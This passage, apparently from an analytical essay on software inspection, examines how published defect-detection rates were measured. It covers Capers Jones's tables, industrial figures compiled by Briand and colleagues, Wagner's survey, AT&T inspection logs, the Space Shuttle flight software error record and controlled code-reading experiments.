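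Every version has 1,500 requirements defects and 900 documentation defects, and the first six have 1,875 design defects. With 1,500 function points, these are exactly 1.00, 0.60 and 1.25 defects per function point, the same as the US averages. Coding defects range from 630 to 7,500, but there are exactly 20 per thousand lines of code in all ten languages. Bad fixes are always 9 percent of the other defects. Real programmers working in ten languages would not produce such regular results.

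Derek Jones concluded that the "defect potentials" had no connection with defects that anyone had found. This doesn't prove that Capers Jones calculated his inspection rates similarly, but his business included software that predicted defects from a project's size, and readers of his tables often can't tell a prediction from a measurement.

Bolton thanked Laurent Bossavit, who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, for help with both of his posts. The book is about how folklore in the field turns into accepted fact. *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Ladkin, 2018) lists four themes, and Jones's removal rates are not among them, but the book's general complaint still applies to the rates. In *Prelude*, Bossavit objects to claims that are hard to check because they rest on papers that are obscure, out of print or behind a paywall. Bolton spent over a hundred dollars on three of Jones's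 books and still couldn't trace the numbers to their source.

### Using the tables anyway

Jones isn't among the commenters on Bolton's post about the frozen table. His supporters have defended him in more general terms. In *Patterns of Success*, an interview with Jones, John (2010) praises his "very scientific approach" to gathering data. Rex Black, a testing consultant, wrote in an endorsement printed in Jones and Bonsignour's *The Economics of Software Quality* that he always turns to Jones first for credible metrics. Neither explains where any particular figure came from.

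Kelly offers a better defence in *More facts and figures from Capers Jones*. Jones acknowledged that less than 1 percent of the necessary data was available, and Kelly asks whether those who say Jones is wrong have better data. The question is fair, but a shortage of data is a reason to use wide ranges instead of trusting an average of 85 percent.

The 90-day rule is still a useful convention because companies that use the same cut-off can at least compare their results. The model projects, once corrected, are useful for showing how several imperfect stages combine. Jones ranks formal inspections above informal reviews, and both above most single tests. His ranking has some value as the opinion of someone who saw a great many projects, but it isn't strong evidence that switching from informal to formal reviews would produce the gap in his table, since companies that hold formal inspections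 differ in other ways.

The tables also don't independently confirm Fagan's results, because both may draw partly on the same projects. Jones began collecting data at IBM in the decade when Fagan developed inspections there.

Anyone who uses these rates for planning should try the whole range. If a code inspection finds 60 defects, about 11 remain at Jones's average rate of 85 percent, 2 or 3 at his maximum of 96 percent, and 40 at his minimum of 60 percent.

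## Company figures from 19 to 93 percent

Many published rates come from named companies, unlike Jones's averages, which nobody can trace to particular projects. In 1997, Briand and colleagues collected most of the rates then in print to build a benchmark for companies to judge their own inspections against. The company rates ranged from 19 percent, for a project at Hewlett-Packard (HP), to 93 percent, which Fagan reported for IBM Respond.

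### Eleven rates and few denominators

The table shows the industrial figures in their collection, except for Fagan's cases and Jones's averages. It also leaves out general remarks, such as Shirey's statement that inspections typically find 60 to 70 percent of defects, because these may only repeat other people's measurements.

| Organisation or project | Material inspected | Defects in the denominator | Share found |
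|---|---|---|---|
| Bull HN Information Systems | Code for a control microprocessor | Those known after system test | About 70% |
| HP, one division | Mainly code | Not given | 60–70% |
| ICL | Not given | Not given | 57.7% |
| Real-time system, 700,000 lines | Designs | Not given | 54% |
| Same system | Code | Not given | 64% |
| AT&T Bell Laboratories | Code | Not given | Over 70% |
| IBM Rochester | Code | Not given | 60% |
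| IBM Rochester | Pseudocode (programs in outline) | Not given | 80% |
| IBM Rochester | Module and interface specifications | Not given | 88% |
| Cardiac Pacemakers | Life-critical software | Faults detected during development | 70–90% |
| HP, sales and inventory system | Code | Only defects that testing could also have found | 19% |

The median of these eleven rates is about 65 percent, taking the midpoint of each range and counting "over 70" as 70. Apart from the last row, the rates agree fairly well, considering how different the projects were. But most have no stated denominator, and those from Bull and Cardiac Pacemakers count only defects found before release. A fault discovered only when a pacemaker was in use would therefore not lower Cardiac Pacemakers' 70 to 90 percent.

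Collofello and Woodfield studied the real-time system, which over 400 developers built over several years. They also measured testing, which found 38 percent of defects. They probably kept counting defects after testing ended, because otherwise testing's rate would have been close to 100 percent. That makes their study one of the more useful entries, although its rates are among the lower ones. If the stages worked independently, inspecting and testing the code would together remove 78 percent of coding defects, compared with 38 percent for testing alone.

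At IBM Rochester, inspectors caught a larger share of the defects in documents written earlier in development. Specifications are shorter than code and may be easier to check. The pattern could also come from how defects were recorded. When a tester traces a failure to a bad specification, the programmer may log it as a code defect, which makes the specification inspection look more effective than it was. On the real-time system, inspections caught 54 percent of defects in designs and 64 percent in code, the reverse of the Rochester order, so the Rochester figures don't establish a general rule.

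Briand and colleagues also mention that some organisations pool the defects from all their documents and calculate one rate, while others calculate a rate for each document and average the rates. The percentage alone doesn't show which method an organisation used. Suppose inspectors find 90 of 100 defects in one document and 2 of 10 in another. The pooled rate is 92/110, or 84 percent, but the average of the two rates is 55 percent.

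### How HP got 19 percent

The lowest rate, 19 percent, comes from a sales and inventory tracking system at HP, a batch program written in COBOL. Franz and Shih's figure covers only the kinds of defect that testing could also have found.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Inspectors find 100 defects, of which 20 would have made a test fail. The other 80 include misleading comments, duplicated code and confusing error messages. Testers then find 85 defects that the inspectors missed.

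| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All defects | 100/185 | 54% |
| Defects that testing could find | 20/105 | 19% |

The published figure for the same inspection could therefore have been 54 percent, close to the figure for the design inspections on the real-time system. The actual proportions at HP may have been quite different.

The narrow rate is the better one for judging how much work inspections save testers. Briand and colleagues use this formula for the share of defect-detection costs that code inspections save, compared with testing alone:

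saving = p × (1 − cost per defect in inspection / cost per defect in testing)

Franz and Shih put the time per defect at one hour for code inspections and six hours for testing, so a detection rate of 19 percent would save about 16 percent of the time that testing alone would take. The saving is modest, but it means an inspection can miss most defects and still save more time than it takes.

Even the 16 percent may be too high, because it assumes that the figure of one hour per defect covers the same defects as the 19 percent. If HP divided its inspection hours by everything the inspectors found, each defect that a test could have caught took more than an hour to find. In the example above, only a fifth of the findings were of that kind, so each would have taken five hours, and the saving would drop to 3 percent. The other 80 findings would then have to justify most of the inspection time.

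### One benchmark from several definitions

Briand and colleagues turned the published rates into ranges:

| Inspection | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 25% | 57% | 84% | 55% |
| Code | 19% | 57% | 70% | 49% |

They treated each range as a triangular distribution, in which values become steadily rarer towards both ends. Its mean, shown in the last column, is the average of the minimum, most likely and maximum values. They then drew 2,000 random combinations of detection rates and costs, in which adding code inspections to testing saved an average of 39 percent of the cost of finding defects.

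The ends of these ranges don't measure the same thing, although drawing from a range is a sensible way to handle such scattered data. One range runs from HP's 19 percent, which is a narrowly defined rate, to Bull's 70 percent, which has no such restriction. The 25 percent for designs is Jones's figure for informal reviews, not formal inspections.

The middle values are also less reliable than they look. For code, Briand and colleagues averaged five sources, apparently including a laboratory experiment by Myers with a rate of 38 percent. Without it, the most likely value would be about 62 percent instead of 57. For designs, they took the midpoint, 57 percent, between the 54 percent on the real-time system and an industry average from Jones. That average must have been about 60 percent, far below the 87 percent he published for formal design inspections in 2011.

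### "Peer reviews catch 60 percent of the defects"

Many people know the industrial evidence only as a rule of thumb, which Boehm and Basili (2001) stated in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* as "Peer reviews catch 60 percent of the defects". Boehm had used the same number in a 1987 magazine column. By 2001 the two had seen studies with rates from 31 to 93 percent and a median of around 60, and they decided that 60 percent was still a reasonable estimate.

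The rule covers peer reviews in general, including methods less formal than Fagan's. Boehm and Basili don't list the studies behind it. They attribute the spread partly to the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the system, and how many of its defects are easier to find by running it. Those include concurrency defects, which appear when several parts of a program run at once, and defects in algorithms. Because 60 percent is the median, about half of the studies had lower rates, so even if the published studies are typical, a manager who plans on 60 percent has roughly an even chance of catching a smaller share.

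In 2002, Basili and other specialists discussed the rule at an expert workshop, where participants offered their own data. O'Neill gave separate ranges for organisations at different levels of process maturity, meaning how consistently they follow a defined way of developing software. Separate ranges are more informative than a single figure, but mature organisations probably also keep better records of the defects that inspections miss, which lowers their measured rate.

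Basili, Vinter and Port disagreed over whether to count defects found after release. Counting them lowers the rate, so a review that had caught exactly 60 percent of the defects known at release would no longer meet the rule once users reported another.

The participants settled on the wording "more than half". ICL's 57.7 percent fits this wording but is too low for the old one. HP's 19 percent is too low for both, unless one counts the defects that testing couldn't have found.

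"More than half" is easier to defend than 60 percent, but it still counts every defect equally. Boehm and Basili's list includes an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3 percent of the defects caused about 90 percent of the downtime. In a program with 1,000 defects, that would be three defects. If reviewers have a 60 percent chance of catching each one independently, they catch all three only 22 percent of the time. A review could therefore catch 60 percent of all defects and still miss those that cause most of the downtime.

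### Why Wagner's average is only 34 percent

In Wagner's 2006 survey, inspections had a mean effectiveness of 34 percent and a median of 30 percent, about half of Boehm and Basili's figure. Wagner reviewed 68 papers on testing, inspection and automatic code analysis to find typical values for a model of their costs and benefits. Many of the papers lacked sample sizes, so Wagner weighted every result equally.

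Sorting the inspection results by type explains most of the difference:

| Type of result | Entries | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from companies or industry | 3 | 73% |
| Experiments and similar studies | 17 | 39% |
| One experiment, divided by reading time | 16 | 15% |
| All entries | 36 | 31% |

(The total comes to 31 percent instead of Wagner's 34, probably because the survey combined a few entries differently. For this table, HP's range of 60 to 70 percent counts as 65, and Jones's statement that inspections can exceed 60 percent counts as 60.)

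The 16 low entries among Wagner's 36 all come from one experiment by Biffl and Halling. Some readers used a checklist, and others read from the viewpoint of a user, designer or tester. Wagner lists a rate for each of these four groups in each of four two-hour periods. The rates range from 8.5 to 20.9 percent.

It isn't clear from the survey whether each rate covers the defects found during that period or the defects found by readers who took that long. If it covers the period, the checklist readers found 67 percent in eight hours, which the survey splits into four results averaging 17 percent. If it covers the readers, several of the low rates come from people who read for less than two hours. Either way, the rates aren't comparable with a team's result at HP or IBM. Without these entries, the mean rises to 44 percent and the median to 38.5 percent.

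Much of the remaining gap arises because some figures are for individuals and others are for teams. One entry, for example, is the 52 percent of defects that inspectors found individually in an experiment. Other entries describe second inspections of material that a team had already inspected. In most of these studies, researchers also knew of defects that nobody reported, and a company can't count those.

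The survey's maximum of 92.7 percent has the opposite problem. It is the sum of the 85.4 percent of defects that early inspections found in the Space Shuttle's software and the 7.3 percent that later inspections found. It rounds to 93 percent, which is both the top of Boehm and Basili's range and Fagan's figure for IBM Respond. Boehm and Basili's 93 percent isn't the rate for a single inspection, whichever project it came from.

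Wagner also used four of the papers behind the company table, those on Bull, ICL, the real-time system and HP's sales system, but took only cost figures from them. Adding their five detection rates to the 20 entries left after removing Biffl and Halling's gives a mean of 46 percent, still well below 60 percent, partly because the five include HP's 19 percent.

Wagner's averages for testing and inspections don't help much in choosing between them for a particular team. The mean for testing is 50 percent, far higher than the mean for inspections, but when Collofello and Woodfield measured both on the real-time system, testing found 38 percent of defects and each type of inspection found more than half. The pooled testing figures come from different programs and different kinds of study, and the highest, 89 percent, is for several test techniques that together found 25 of 28 faults.

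### What inspectors write down

The rates so far depend heavily on how many defects the inspectors found, and that number can be inflated. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) checked what such a count includes. They followed a team at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that was writing a compiler for the programmers of a telephone switch. The team held 88 inspections in 18 months and wrote over 55,000 new lines of C++.

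One of the researchers joined the team and attended 125 of the 130 inspection meetings. He made sure that inspectors didn't add anything to their preparation notes that they had only heard at the meeting. After the authors had dealt with the reported problems, he interviewed them about any questionable data. The researchers then sorted everything logged at the meetings into three groups:

| Result | Share of logged items |
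|---|---|
| True defects: the author corrected a violation of the requirements or design, or made the program more efficient | 18% |
| Soft maintenance: the author changed the code only for readability or to follow coding standards | 60% |
| False positives: the author changed nothing | 22% |

An even smaller share of the issues that inspectors noted while preparing, only 13 percent, were true defects, and the teams dropped about a quarter of the issues at their meetings. The share of true defects had been higher in the first 17 inspections. In a preliminary report on these, with the same title, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994) counted 17 percent true defects in the preparation notes and 25 percent in the meeting logs. A company that judged inspections by a short trial could have formed too favourable an impression.

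These percentages depend on the code authors' judgement. An author who doesn't understand a complaint, or doesn't want to, may leave the code unchanged, and a real defect then counts as a false positive. But Porter and colleagues had good reason to wait for the repairs, because someone who has tried to fix a problem usually understands it better than the people who argued about it in a meeting.

Other data suggest that the AT&T team wasn't unusual. Wagner cites a large study by O'Neill in which 44 percent of the defects found by inspections concerned documentation, 21 percent the use of standards, and 8 percent logic. Briand and colleagues cite a small warehouse-inventory project whose design inspections took 1.0 hours per defect and 4.8 hours per major defect (one that would affect execution), so only about one defect in five was major. In IBM's parts-tracking system, 30 percent of defects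 were major.

Suppose a company counts every logged item as a defect found, while testers and users report only true defects. If its logs look like those at AT&T, its rate changes considerably once someone cleans up the count:

| Rate with every logged item | Without false positives | True defects only |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 21% |
| 70% | 65% | 30% |
| 80% | 76% | 42% |
| 90% | 88% | 62% |

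Soft maintenance items affect the rates much more than false positives, which make little difference. A published rate of 70 percent could mean that inspectors caught 70 percent of the true defects, or only 30 percent. The lower figure is the worst case, since a careful company would have removed at least some of these items before calculating its rate. For most of the published rates, we can't tell whether the company did this.

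Soft maintenance can be worth doing because readable code is easier to change later, but it isn't a good measure of how many defects a team can find. Porter and colleagues traced most of it to disagreements over coding style, with some reviewers always reporting style issues and others never reporting them.

### Success stories

According to the preliminary AT&T report, most articles about inspections are case studies of successful use. Briand and colleagues expected their own data to be biased towards success too, partly because organisations with discouraging results may never collect enough data to publish.

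They tested how much the bias could matter by lowering the assumed detection rates and counting how many simulated inspections kept the same grade on their five-level benchmark. At least three quarters of code inspections kept their grade as long as the assumed minimum was no more than 15 percent too high. They thought the literature would have to be "quite biased" for the error to be larger than that, but admitted the question was open.

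This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the 15 percent refers to the width of the range, as the size of their steps suggests, the minimum for code inspections could drop from 19 to about 11 percent. That would lower the average of the distribution by less than three percentage points. Selective publication could easily distort the average by more than that, because it affects the typical rate as well as the lowest one. The test also shows only that companies would keep roughly the same grades, not that the average is correct.

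Franz and Shih published HP's 19 percent even though it was by far the lowest rate in the collection, presumably because finding a defect by inspection took one hour instead of six. This is slight evidence that companies publish when inspections save money, not only when they find nearly every defect. If so, detection rates may be less biased than reported savings.

Reports of savings can also leave out delays. *A Review of Software Inspections* concludes that writers often overstate the benefits of inspections and understate their drawbacks, particularly on large projects. In its example, each release of the same AT&T telephone switch could need about 1,500 inspections with four or more participants, and arranging them all lengthened one release from an estimated 60 weeks to 70.

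Porter and colleagues avoided much of the publication bias by choosing their project before anyone knew how the inspections would turn out, and by reporting results while most of the work was still ahead. But they couldn't calculate a detection rate. They rejected capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between inspectors' findings, because inspectors often found completely different defects. The alternative was to follow the code through testing and into use, but in 1997 they were still setting up the records for that.

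## Space Shuttle flight software

NASA and its contractors kept the long-term records that Porter and colleagues lacked, tracking errors in the Space Shuttle's flight software from before the first launch in 1981 until after the last in 2011. They reviewed the software more thoroughly than almost any company could afford to, but after nearly five years of flights it still contained more than 300 undetected errors.

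### 420,000 lines and 275 people

IBM developed the Shuttle's main program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), which throttled the engines, controlled the spacecraft's orientation and guided its landings. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that PASS had about 420,000 lines of code and that roughly 275 people supported it. Four onboard computers ran identical copies and compared results every few milliseconds, which protected the crew if one computer failed but not if the program was wrong. A fifth computer therefore ran a smaller backup program that another contractor, Rockwell, had written separately.

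*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports that a new release came out about once a year and took up to 28 months to develop, so teams worked on several at once. An average release had about 45,000 new or changed lines. In 1988 NASA began paying a separate contractor to check the developers' work, which eventually cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3 percent of the total software budget. This implies a budget of over $100 million a year, or more than $2,000 for each new or changed line.

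The teams held inspections at every step of development. When anyone found a fault, the teams removed it, looked for its root cause, corrected the step that should have caught it and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. They also recorded how long the fault had been there and why nobody had found it earlier, information needed to calculate DRE fairly.

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reproduces several of these investigations. In one case from 1983, a programmer left out a pair of statements that should have enclosed a block of code. If an astronaut typed an invalid number into a certain display, the computer correctly showed an error message but then overwrote tables that the rest of the system depended on. The Shuttle flew 14 missions with this defect before IBM's developers noticed it in April 1986.

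The investigators concluded that the code review should have caught the defect, since the design showed the missing statements. But the block was two and a half pages long and contained several similar pairs of statements, which made the missing outer pair hard to notice. The unit testers had run the faulty code, but they recorded only what happened inside the module, and the damage was outside it. Later testers checked that the error message appeared but didn't notice that anything else had happened.

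### What the 80 and 98 percent include

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives the best-known figures for the Shuttle, which come from IBM's own measurements. IBM found about 80 percent of errors before it assembled a release's separate modules into a complete program, and 98 percent before it first released the program.

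Both figures cover all of IBM's checks on its own work, so neither is a rate for inspections alone. The 98 percent includes IBM's tests of the assembled program. Those tests and any other checks after the build accounted for 18 of the remaining 20 percentage points.

The 92.7 percent in Wagner's survey, by contrast, is for inspections alone. *Journey to a Mature Software Process* (Billings, Clifton and colleagues, 1994) reported it as 85.4 percent for inspections before the build and 7.3 percent for other inspections. That left 7.3 percent for everything else, so the other inspections caught half of the defects that the pre-build inspections had missed.

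| Share found | When | Activities included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | Before the build | All of IBM's internal checks | National Research Council |
| About 98% | Before release | All of IBM's internal checks, including tests of the assembled program | National Research Council |
| 85.4% | Before the build | Inspections only | Billings and colleagues |
| 7.3% | Not given | Other inspections | Billings and colleagues |

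The first and third rows can't both describe the same defects, because inspections alone can't find more than inspections and all other checks together. The two sources may cover different years, stop counting at different dates or treat minor defects differently, and any of these could explain such a small discrepancy. For example, if people later found another 7 defects for every 100 already counted, 85.4 percent would fall to about 80. Wagner's survey doesn't give the number of defects or releases used to calculate the percentages, so the safest conclusion is that inspections found roughly four fifths of the known defects.

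That rate is higher than most of those that Briand and colleagues collected. It also casts doubt on Capers Jones's industry average of 85 percent for code inspections, because an ordinary company is unlikely to match a team that spent over $2,000 a line and changed its procedures after every mistake.

Zelkowitz and Rus report that the PASS developer found 81 percent of defects early, which they define as more than 400 days before release. This figure is based on when defects were found, so it does not confirm an inspection catch rate. The developer began tracking defects only when a module became part of a build, so the count apparently leaves out most of what the first inspections found.

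### Questions the inspectors didn't ask

The National Research Council's committee thought the contractors' procedures were generally well designed. However, it found that inspectors mainly checked whether two descriptions of the same module agreed, such as its requirements and its design. They paid much less attention to rare conditions, to other contractors' programs and to whether the requirements were right.

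Rare conditions included crew mistakes, hardware failures and errors elsewhere in the software. The inspectors explicitly considered these only when looking at how a loop ends and how code behaves if it needs several passes to finish a task. By 1993 the Shuttle had flown with nine errors that only rare conditions would trigger and that were rated "severity 1", meaning they could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. (Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee says that only eight severity 1 errors of any kind had flown.) Herbert Hecht, who studied the error reports on two releases, found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems in late testing. He estimated that handling them better at earlier stages could prevent over half of all failures and over two thirds of the most serious ones.

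The question about multiple passes seems to have come from a training session in September 1981. The crew of the second mission was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. Orr explains that the simulated third engine had failed about one second after the second engine. This restarted a piece of code before it had finished its first pass, and the computers jumped to an unrelated part of the program. The backup worked, but the first mission had already flown with the error.

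IBM then audited all the code that needed several passes, and added the question to its inspections. The audit missed a similar error in the same area of the program. Apparently someone examined the right variable but dismissed the problem because the requirements did not make clear whether the dangerous sequence of events could occur. The error stayed in the software until 1986 and was present on 24 missions.

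Inspectors had trouble with interfaces because they relied on written descriptions of the other contractors' programs. In 1983, PASS sent the backup program four guidance values in the wrong order. People preparing the crew's simulator found the mistake as soon as they ran the two programs together. The committee wrote that the Shuttle had flown with this error, but Orr lists it as one that never flew. Intermetrics, the independent contractor, reported four severity 1 problems between the two programs, one of which could have shut down all the main engines.

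The most public failure of this kind occurred on April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled first launch. When the crew and technicians tried to start the backup program, it could not synchronise properly with PASS, which was already running (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*).

In 1982, IBM inspected a very small change but released it without a test, and a simpler mistake got through. The change turned a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g into a value that NASA could set for each mission. The value supplied was 1.61, the same acceleration in feet per second squared, but the program read it as 1.61 g. Astronauts discovered the error in the simulator before the software flew.

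### The Intelsat rendezvous

In 1992, as the Shuttle Endeavour approached an Intelsat communications satellite, the routine that calculates rendezvous paths failed to produce an answer. The National Research Council attributed the failure to mixing single- and double-precision numbers.

A single-precision number holds about seven significant digits and a double-precision one about sixteen. The rendezvous routine starts from an approximate answer and improves it until the remaining error is small enough. Suppose that "small enough" means one part in a billion, but the routine rounds one of its values to seven digits at every step. The rounding error can then be larger than the permitted error, so the routine may go on correcting its answer forever. (The one part in a billion is an invented figure.)

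The requirements specified the precision of these variables, and IBM's programmers followed them. An inspector comparing the code with the requirements would have found that they matched. The software also passed its tests before the flight, and an IBM manager said afterwards that it "had been properly coded". The committee concluded that the routine would have worked if all its variables had been double-precision. Programmers normally used single precision to save memory, and continued to do so even after the computers' memory had more than doubled.

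There had been two chances to prevent the failure. Rockwell's coding standard for the backup program required a written justification before a programmer put a double-precision result into a single-precision variable, but IBM's inspection procedure had no rule against mixing the two. After an earlier error, NASA had asked Intermetrics to look for such problems, and Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 mixed-precision assignments in PASS. To save money, the programme then limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, and the rendezvous routine wasn't one of them. The committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been free to continue.

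The effect of this failure on a detection rate depends on the definition of a defect. The routine had no defect if only departures from the specification count. If anything that makes the software fail counts, it had one, but a team that traces each defect to its source would attribute it to the requirements rather than the code inspection. The code inspection could therefore have a perfect measured rate even though the computer gave the astronauts no answer.

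### Errors older than the first flight

Before the first launch, NASA and its contractors recorded 2,764 errors in versions of PASS that IBM had released for testing, training and ground work. About one in 50 of the errors found later in the software for ascent and landing could have killed the crew, and from that rate Orr estimates that about 55 of the earlier errors were as serious.

According to *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011), which Orr cites, PASS still contained over 300 undiscovered errors at the time of the Challenger accident in January 1986. People found these errors over the next 25 years, so a detection rate calculated in 1986 would have left all of them out of the denominator.

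Although software didn't cause the accident, the contractors used the long break in flights that followed to search the program again for errors similar to those they had already found. They found five more that could have killed a crew and had been present on earlier flights. Three dated from before the first launch.

One of the three was a wrong starting value of 0, instead of 3, for a variable that recorded how many engines had been running. It mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of the boosters igniting, and Orr puts the probability of that at around 1 in 100,000. Neither a test nor a flight was likely to reveal it. Someone at McDonnell Douglas, a NASA subcontractor, found it by reading the code in April 1988, although the team's standards for starting values had covered this kind of mistake since before the first launch.

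Orr counts 17 severity 1 errors, the worst kind, in released versions of PASS from 1981 onwards. Running the software revealed ten of them, and analysing it without running it revealed the other seven.

The 300 errors are also only the ones that somebody eventually found. The number that nobody found depends on how quickly errors came to light. If people found the same share of the remaining errors every year for 25 years, and found 300 in all, the totals would be:

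| Share of remaining errors found each year (assumed) | Errors present in 1986 | Still unfound after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 563 | 263 |
| 6% | 381 | 81 |
| 10% | 323 | 23 |

The actual rate probably varied, since the search after the accident was unusually intensive and the easiest errors would have been found first. If the rate fell in later years, more errors remained than an estimate that assumes a constant rate would indicate.

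By 1993, no severity 1 error had caused a problem in flight, but twelve less serious errors had. Three of these threatened the mission, and crews and ground staff worked around the other nine. Nancy Leveson, who chaired the 1993 committee, wrote in Communications of the ACM that claims of "bug free" Shuttle software are untrue, but called the software a remarkable achievement.

The flight record is a poor guide to the number of defects because most of the dangerous ones needed an emergency to trigger them. The Shuttle could fly dozens of normal missions without running the code that handles two failed engines.

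### Counting defects in reused code

Zelkowitz and Rus calculate that a typical Shuttle release changed only about 6 percent of the core program, so inspectors mostly read changes to code that other people had inspected years before.

Because a release contains both old and new code, its "detection rate" is ambiguous. Suppose the old code contains 300 latent defects, and a new release adds 100 more. If inspectors find 90 of the new ones and none of the old ones, they have caught 90 percent of the defects in the changes but only 22.5 percent of the defects in the program. The first figure describes the inspectors' work, and the second is closer to what matters to an astronaut. If someone later finds an old defect while working on the new release, it counts against the wrong inspection unless the team traces it to the release that introduced it.

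Comparisons between releases are also difficult. Zelkowitz and Rus give the share of defects found early for ten releases, labelled I to R:

| Release | Found early | Found late | Share found early |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 32 | 13 | 71% |
| J | 139 | 52 | 73% |
| M | 114 | 10 | 92% |
| R | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| All ten | 886 | 209 | 81% |

The share seems to have improved, and Zelkowitz and Rus partly credit the independent contractor. But release I had been in use for years longer than release R, which gave people more time to find its late defects. Another 16 late discoveries would lower release R's share to 71 percent as well.

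Between 1988 and 1999 the independent contractor raised 164 issues in the three highest severity classes, and 80 of them led to actual or planned changes in the software. It raised 33 of the 80 after the release had gone to NASA, including five of severity 1, so the developers' inspections and tests had missed them. The other 84 required no change to the software, usually because the problem was an unclear document or a test that needed more explanation.

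The Shuttle programme did poorly on a measure managers often use, how quickly a team fixes known defects. The serious issues that the independent contractor had closed by 1999 had stayed open for an average of 284 days, and one had stayed open for 3,049 days, more than eight years. Of the 773 issues whose status was known, 312 were still open.

The team generally left minor defects alone until it had to change the same module for another reason, because it wanted to avoid bad fixes. Only two of the 312 open issues were severity 1, both in the backup program, and about 250 were in the two lowest severity classes.

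NASA also issued waivers, which are formal decisions to fly with a known problem because the risk is acceptable. The National Research Council counted 50 waivers for PASS on one mission, STS-52. Three covered errors that could in theory have destroyed the Shuttle, but only in circumstances that its procedures or physical limits were supposed to rule out. Calculations of defect removal efficiency normally count all such errors as removed once they are found, even though these were still in the software when it flew.

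## Experiments with a known set of defects

People kept finding old errors in the Shuttle's software for 25 years after the Challenger accident, and each one should count toward the total when calculating what share of defects some much earlier inspection caught. Experiments avoid this problem by starting with a program whose defects the researchers have already listed.

In an experiment, researchers can also have many readers look for the same defects in one program. Companies rarely pay several teams to inspect the same code, so a team with a high detection rate may be good at inspecting or may just have had an easy program.

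The main drawback is limited realism. Participants usually have only a few hours, so the programs are short. Researchers who plant defects have to guess what typical mistakes look like, while those who reuse programmers' real mistakes can include only the ones somebody has already found, which leaves out the hardest to find. Lott and Rombach (1996) point out in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* that small pieces of code and student readers make it easier to tell what caused a result, but that the result may not hold for professionals working on large systems.

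### Fifteen defects in 63 statements

*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. The participants were 59 experienced data processing professionals, all IBM employees taking a course. They looked for 15 known defects in a 63-statement PL/I program that arranged text into lines.

Sixteen people tested the program using only its specification, and another 16 could also see the code. The other 27 formed nine review teams of three. Each reviewer studied the code individually, then met with their team for up to 90 minutes. Lott and Rombach call the review procedure ad hoc, so it was less strict than a formal inspection.

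The review teams found an average of 38 percent of the defects, or 5.7 out of 15. The testers found about as many. According to Wagner, the reviews took 75 person-minutes per defect, compared with 37 for testing from the specification and 29 for testing with the code.

Myers didn't assign people to the groups at random. On average, the reviewers knew PL/I better than the testers, and more of them had taken part in walkthroughs or inspections before. This should have helped them, so a weak group is unlikely to explain the 38 percent. But about four in ten of the reviewers had no experience of such reviews.

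Even a known set of defects depends on someone's judgement. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused Myers's program but left out some of the more controversial defects, and their version had nine. If all the defects that Myers's average team found were among those nine, its detection rate would have been 63 percent instead of 38. The teams probably found some of the controversial defects too, so 63 percent is an upper limit, but in such a small program the choice of which defects to count can change the rate a lot.

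### Code reading against testing

Basili and Selby ran their experiment three times, twice with students at the University of Maryland (42 in all) and once with 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals averaged ten years' experience and wrote ground support software for satellites.

Each participant worked alone and used three methods, each on a different program:

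- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the code did, combined these descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification. They couldn't run the program.
- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing the code.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement in the code, and only afterwards saw the specification and checked the output against it.

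The professionals found 50 percent of the defects on average. The differences Basili and Selby report between the methods imply detection rates of about 60 percent for code reading, 50 percent for functional testing and 39 percent for structural testing. Code readers also worked faster, finding 3.3 defects an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The professionals had expected functional testing, which they used most in their jobs, to be the most effective.

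The choice of program made an even bigger difference. Dividing the average number of defects found by the number present gives these rates for the professionals, with all three methods combined:

| Program | Lines | Known defects | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routines for handling lists | 147 | 7 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 28% |

The rate falls as the programs get longer, but three programs are too few to show that length was the reason. The list routines had an unusual set of defects. Six of the seven were off-by-one mistakes, such as reporting that a list with one element was empty or letting a sixth element into a list with room for five. Someone who understood one of these mistakes would have known where to look for the others.

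Individual results ranged from no defects found in a session to all of them, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Experience explains little of this variation. The most senior group found 5.0 defects per program and the most junior 3.9, but across all 74 participants, years of professional experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of defects found.

Code reading wasn't always the best method. In one of the student groups it did as well as functional testing, and in the other the methods didn't differ significantly. Hetzel had found reading to be worse than testing in a 1976 experiment that Lott and Rombach describe. Its 39 participants, a mix of graduate students and professionals, worked on three PL/I programs of 64 to 170 statements and earned between $75 and $200 depending on how well they did. There, too, results varied more between programs than between methods.

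Basili and Selby point out that Hetzel and Myers studied other ways of reading code. That difference may explain Myers's result, but Hetzel's technique sounds much like Basili and Selby's, since his readers described the smallest pieces of code first and then combined the descriptions. The choice of programs and people could just as easily explain the disagreement.

### Believing in 75 percent and finding 50

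After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the program's defects they thought they had found. On average, they estimated 75 percent but had found 50 percent.

An error of that size matters if anyone uses the estimate to decide whether the code is ready. A programmer who has found six defects and believes they are 75 percent of the total expects two more, but if they are only 50 percent, six remain.

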